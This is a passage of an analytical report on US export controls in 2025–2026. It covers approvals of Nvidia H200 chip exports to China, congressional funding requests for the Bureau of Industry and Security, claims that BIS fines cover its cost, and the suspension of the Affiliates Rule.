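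The answer to Coons's question was out of date within three months. On 14 July, Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026) that Kessler was counting Hong Kong as well as the mainland.

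Larger deliveries soon followed. By mid-August, the internet companies Tencent and ByteDance (the company behind TikTok) had each received about 10,000 chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, added that most of the chips licensed for each company had to stay outside the mainland. He also argued that Nvidia was too late because Chinese chips had taken over the market. If he is right, the case for using H200 sales to hold back China's chipmakers is weaker.

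The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing figures on 19 November in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Mast used a power in the export control law to release the department's records for December 2025 through May 2026. In those six months, BIS approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million they sought. The chips included Nvidia's H200 and AMD's equivalent, the MI325X. The total also covers weeks after Lutnick's April hearing, so it does not show how many he could have reported to Coons that day.

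The approved chips were only a quarter of what the companies wanted, but more than four times the 200,000 that Lutnick had thought China would make in all of 2025. Alibaba, whose cloud business Hagerty had wanted on the Entity List, got approval for 75,000 chips, Tencent for 150,000, the search company Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for about 31 percent of the approved chips.

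Chris McGuire, a former US official who works on technology competition with China, called that share "astonishing" and questioned whether Commerce had done a serious security review. His criticism is weaker for some of the buyers, which joined the Pentagon's list only after BIS had cleared their licenses, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), citing Bloomberg Law. But Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Commerce defended its approach by saying the January rule imposed significant additional security requirements on applicants.

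Far fewer chips seem to have reached China than the licenses allowed. By November, Reuters had reported deliveries of about 10,000 H200s each to several large internet companies. Even ten such deliveries would be only about a ninth of the approved total. Nvidia said that month that its approvals were for limited volumes and that it had "since stopped shipping H200s to China". It could presumably resume shipments while its licenses remain valid, if both governments allow it.

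## How much money did they seek for export enforcement, and what for?

BIS has to catch both companies that break the conditions of their H200 licenses and smugglers who never apply for a license. In FY2026 it had $122 million and 299 positions to enforce all its export controls, according to *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler's (2026) written testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

Raimondo and Lutnick both wanted a larger BIS, but every year through FY2026 Congress gave them less than they asked for. The sums below cover the whole bureau, including the staff who review license applications.

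| Fiscal year | Requested | Enacted | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY2023 | About $200 million | $191 million | Helped pay for new controls on Russia |
| FY2024 | About $222 million | $191 million | No increase |
| FY2025 | $223 million | $191 million | Senate committee approved about $206 million; the President later withheld $20 million |
| FY2026 | $303 million | $235 million | Senate committee approved $211 million |
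| FY2027 | $450 million | Undecided in early December 2026 | Request would nearly double the budget |

### Raimondo's case and the two reporting rules

In her May 2024 written testimony, Raimondo argued that BIS needed more money because China was channeling technology to its military, Russia was at war with Ukraine and technology was changing fast. She wanted to expand enforcement, hire people with regional expertise and evaluate whether existing controls worked. Evaluation is the hardest of these because BIS can easily count licenses and arrests, but those counts don't measure how much technology China got despite the controls.

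BIS had already grown from 403 funded positions in FY2013 to 585 in FY2024, according to GAO, Congress's audit agency. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and had last studied the needs of the whole bureau in 2016. Appropriators therefore had little basis for judging whether $223 million was the right amount, and the same problem applies to Lutnick's much larger requests.

The $8.9 million that Raimondo sought for AI reporting rules would have paid for staff to run two programs. The first would require American AI developers to tell the government about their most advanced models, called frontier models, and the results of safety tests. Companies with large computing clusters would also have to report. The second would require cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their computers to train frontier models.

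BIS proposed the cloud rule in January 2024 and the developer rule that September. The developer rule would have required quarterly reports from companies training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. BIS had not finalized either rule when President Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which had called for both. The cloud proposal still had a second legal basis, an order on identifying foreign cloud customers that Trump had signed in January 2021. Congress did not provide the staff money, since the full-year continuing resolution kept BIS at its previous funding level.

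In November 2026 BIS took a different approach to foreign customers by restricting whom they could rent computing power to. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license for advanced chips if they know a data center will rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million points on BIS's measure of processing performance, or roughly 760 H200 chips. The rule targets data centers in third countries and can stop some Chinese companies from renting chips they could not import, but it does not replace the safety test results Raimondo wanted from American developers.

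### The blocked emergency money

The $191 million that Congress enacted for FY2025 included $20 million labeled emergency spending, which BIS could use only if the President also designated it as an emergency. In March 2025, Trump refused to do so for 11 appropriations worth nearly $3 billion, including the BIS money. He argued that Congress had used the label to evade spending caps under a 2023 side deal, according to the White House's *Presidential Designation of Funding as an Emergency Requirement* (2025). This left BIS with $171 million, a 10.5 percent cut, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Could See 10.5% Funding Cut in FY 2025, Senator Says* (2025).

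Murray raised this export control money with Lutnick in June, when she called the President's decision illegal. *Senator Murray Statement on Trump’s Sweeping New Illegal Cuts*, from her office, gives her legal argument. The law releases emergency money only if the President designates "all such amounts", so in Murray's view he had to accept or reject the full $12.4 billion and could not choose among the items. Collins, a Republican, joined Murray in a letter to the White House budget director about the decision (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2025).

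The phrase "all such amounts" favors Murray's reading, though Trump had a point about the label, because much of a regulator's work is routine. Lutnick did not address the charge in that exchange and replied only about a separate dispute over technology grants.

The cut may have had little effect on export controls. OpenOMB's *Operations and Administration*, a budget record, lists a transfer of $19.1 million from NOAA to BIS for FY2025, which nearly replaced the blocked sum. The official purpose was to support the President's trade policy. If BIS used the money for its ordinary work, NOAA absorbed most of the cut.

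For the following year, FY2026, the administration also requested $112 million more for BIS than the enacted level, and Kessler called the request the largest investment in the bureau's history, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) assigned $106 million and 226 positions to enforcement, and the other $6 million to engineers who could assess sensitive technologies.

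House appropriators proposed the full $303 million. The Senate committee proposed an increase of only $20 million, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025). The final increase of $44 million was closer to the Senate's figure.

### What would the new money buy?

In April 2026, Moran asked Lutnick how BIS was spending the $44 million. Lutnick said it was hiring more law enforcement officers, whom he called "intellectual police officers" because they work out who is trying to steal American chips and other inventions. He did not say how many BIS had hired or how much of the money it had spent. Moran, who supported the increase, did not ask for either figure, but told Lutnick to let him know what else the bureau needed.

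Torres (2026), in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, puts the FY2027 request at $450 million, an increase of $215 million. Most of the increase would go to the enforcement unit, which would grow from 299 positions to 669, and the number of enforcement officials overseas would rise from 25 to 65. Overseas staff matter for AI chips because smugglers can send the chips through a third country. Kessler cited an indictment of three people over a multibillion-dollar scheme to divert servers with advanced chips through Southeast Asia.

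Kessler wrote that his investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle, and that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". Even the full request would only slightly more than double its staff. The request also included $20 million for investigations that can lead to tariffs on imports, which is separate from stopping chips from leaving the country. The law firm Sheppard Mullin complained in *More Guards, No Guides* that the request focused almost entirely on enforcement and not on help with licensing. That is a fair concern for companies trying to follow the rules, although Kessler did ask for 38 more engineers and technical experts, who would work on both licensing decisions and investigations.

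### Does BIS pay for itself?

Lutnick also justified the spending by telling Moran that BIS "earns significantly more money than we spend", with $308 million in fines the previous year and over $250 million expected in 2026. He made the same case to House appropriators the next day, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*.

Lutnick's figure for 2025 is close to Kessler's, which was $324 million in fines, up from $16 million in 2024. The difference between Kessler's two totals is $308 million, so Lutnick may have mistaken the increase for the total. Both 2025 figures are well above the $191 million Congress enacted for BIS for FY2025, but the 2024 fines would have covered about a twelfth of the bureau's budget.

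A few large cases account for much of the money. Cadence Design Systems, which sells chip design software, agreed in July 2025 to a $95 million BIS penalty for illegal exports. That was about 29 percent of Kessler's total for the year. Cadence also pleaded guilty to a criminal charge, and the civil and criminal cases together cost it more than $140 million.

The 2025 total probably includes criminal penalties as well as the administrative ones that BIS imposes itself. Kessler said in July 2026 that that year's administrative penalties were already double those of 2025. If the whole $324 million had been administrative, the 2026 figure would have been at least $648 million, far more than the cases he named could account for.

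Lutnick's estimate for 2026 appears to depend on a single settlement. Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, agreed to pay $252 million in a case about illegal shipments of that equipment through another country. This alone would take the total past $250 million. Kessler also named a settlement with $36 million in penalties over the diversion of Bosch products to a company on the Entity List. One fewer big case could keep a year's fines from exceeding the budget.

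Large fines also predate the Trump administration. In April 2023, a week before Raimondo's first hearing on AI-era export controls, the hard drive maker Seagate agreed to pay BIS $300 million over sales to Huawei. Kessler's comparison starts in 2024, an unusually weak year. Fines can come long after the offense. Cadence's illegal exports ran from 2015 to 2021, so the 2025 penalty depended heavily on work by earlier investigators, and officers hired in 2026 may not bring in much money for years.

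BIS does not keep the fines. Federal law generally requires agencies to deposit such money in the Treasury, so Congress would still have to appropriate the full $450 million in the CJS bill. At that level, $250 million in fines would no longer cover the cost. A better argument for the officers is that they might stop shipments and deter companies from breaking the rules, although fines could fall if they succeed.

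### Van Hollen and the Affiliates Rule

Van Hollen supported doubling the BIS budget but wanted to know what rules the extra officers would enforce. A larger budget doesn't let them punish a company for a legal sale. Van Hollen asked Lutnick to commit to bringing back the Affiliates Rule if Congress provided the money.

BIS issued the rule in September 2025 to close the gap left by unlisted subsidiaries of companies on the Entity List. For example, it listed the Chinese server maker Inspur Group in March 2023 but did not add six Inspur subsidiaries until March 2025. In the meantime, an American supplier needed a license to sell some products to Inspur Group but not to sell them to those subsidiaries.

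Under the Affiliates Rule, the restrictions apply automatically if listed companies together own at least 50 percent of a firm, directly or through other firms. For example, a firm is covered if one listed company owns 30 percent of it and another owns 25 percent. If listed companies own only 49 percent, the firm is not covered, so a parent could escape the rule by selling a small stake. Still, the rule would spare BIS from finding and listing each majority-owned subsidiary.

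Van Hollen described the rule as a way to stop Chinese companies from evading controls on AI chips. The most advanced chips already need a license for China whether or not the buyer is on the Entity List, so the rule matters more for less sensitive products, such as parts and software that an unlisted company could otherwise buy freely. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated in *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) that suspending the rule for a year would mean only 245 fewer license applications. That number understates the rule's reach, since some suppliers would stop selling to the affected firms rather than apply for licenses.

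The rule was in force for only six weeks. The United States suspended it on 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce in which China agreed to ease its own export controls. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* describes China's promise of general licenses for exports to American users of gallium, germanium, antimony, graphite and rare earths, which are metals used in products such as magnets and weapons. The administration had a serious reason to want these materials, even if getting them meant suspending a useful export control.

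Lutnick gave Van Hollen only part of this explanation. In February 2026 he said the President and the Secretary of State handled relations with China, and mentioned China's "weaponization" of critical minerals. Van Hollen replied that the trade ambassador had told him to ask Lutnick. In April, Lutnick said Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and trade ambassador Jamieson Greer led the trade talks with China, while he focused on the rest of the world. He called the rule "a smart thing for the United States of America to consider" but would not commit to restoring it.

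Both answers may describe how the administration made the decision, but Van Hollen was right to expect Lutnick to explain it, because BIS is part of Lutnick's department and issued both the rule and its suspension. Van Hollen's argument about the money was less complete, because even if the Affiliates Rule never came back, more officers could still pursue smuggling and other violations of the remaining rules, as officers did in the Applied Materials case.

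The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had written the suspension so that the rule would return automatically on 10 November 2026, but its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. BIS gave no reason in the notice, which Kessler signed, and reported no findings from the national security review it had said it would continue during the first year.

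China announced the same day the US extension was published that it was extending its own suspension of export controls on 16 American entities by two months. It said this followed from the latest round of trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Unless BIS acts again, the Affiliates Rule will take effect when the US extension runs out in January.
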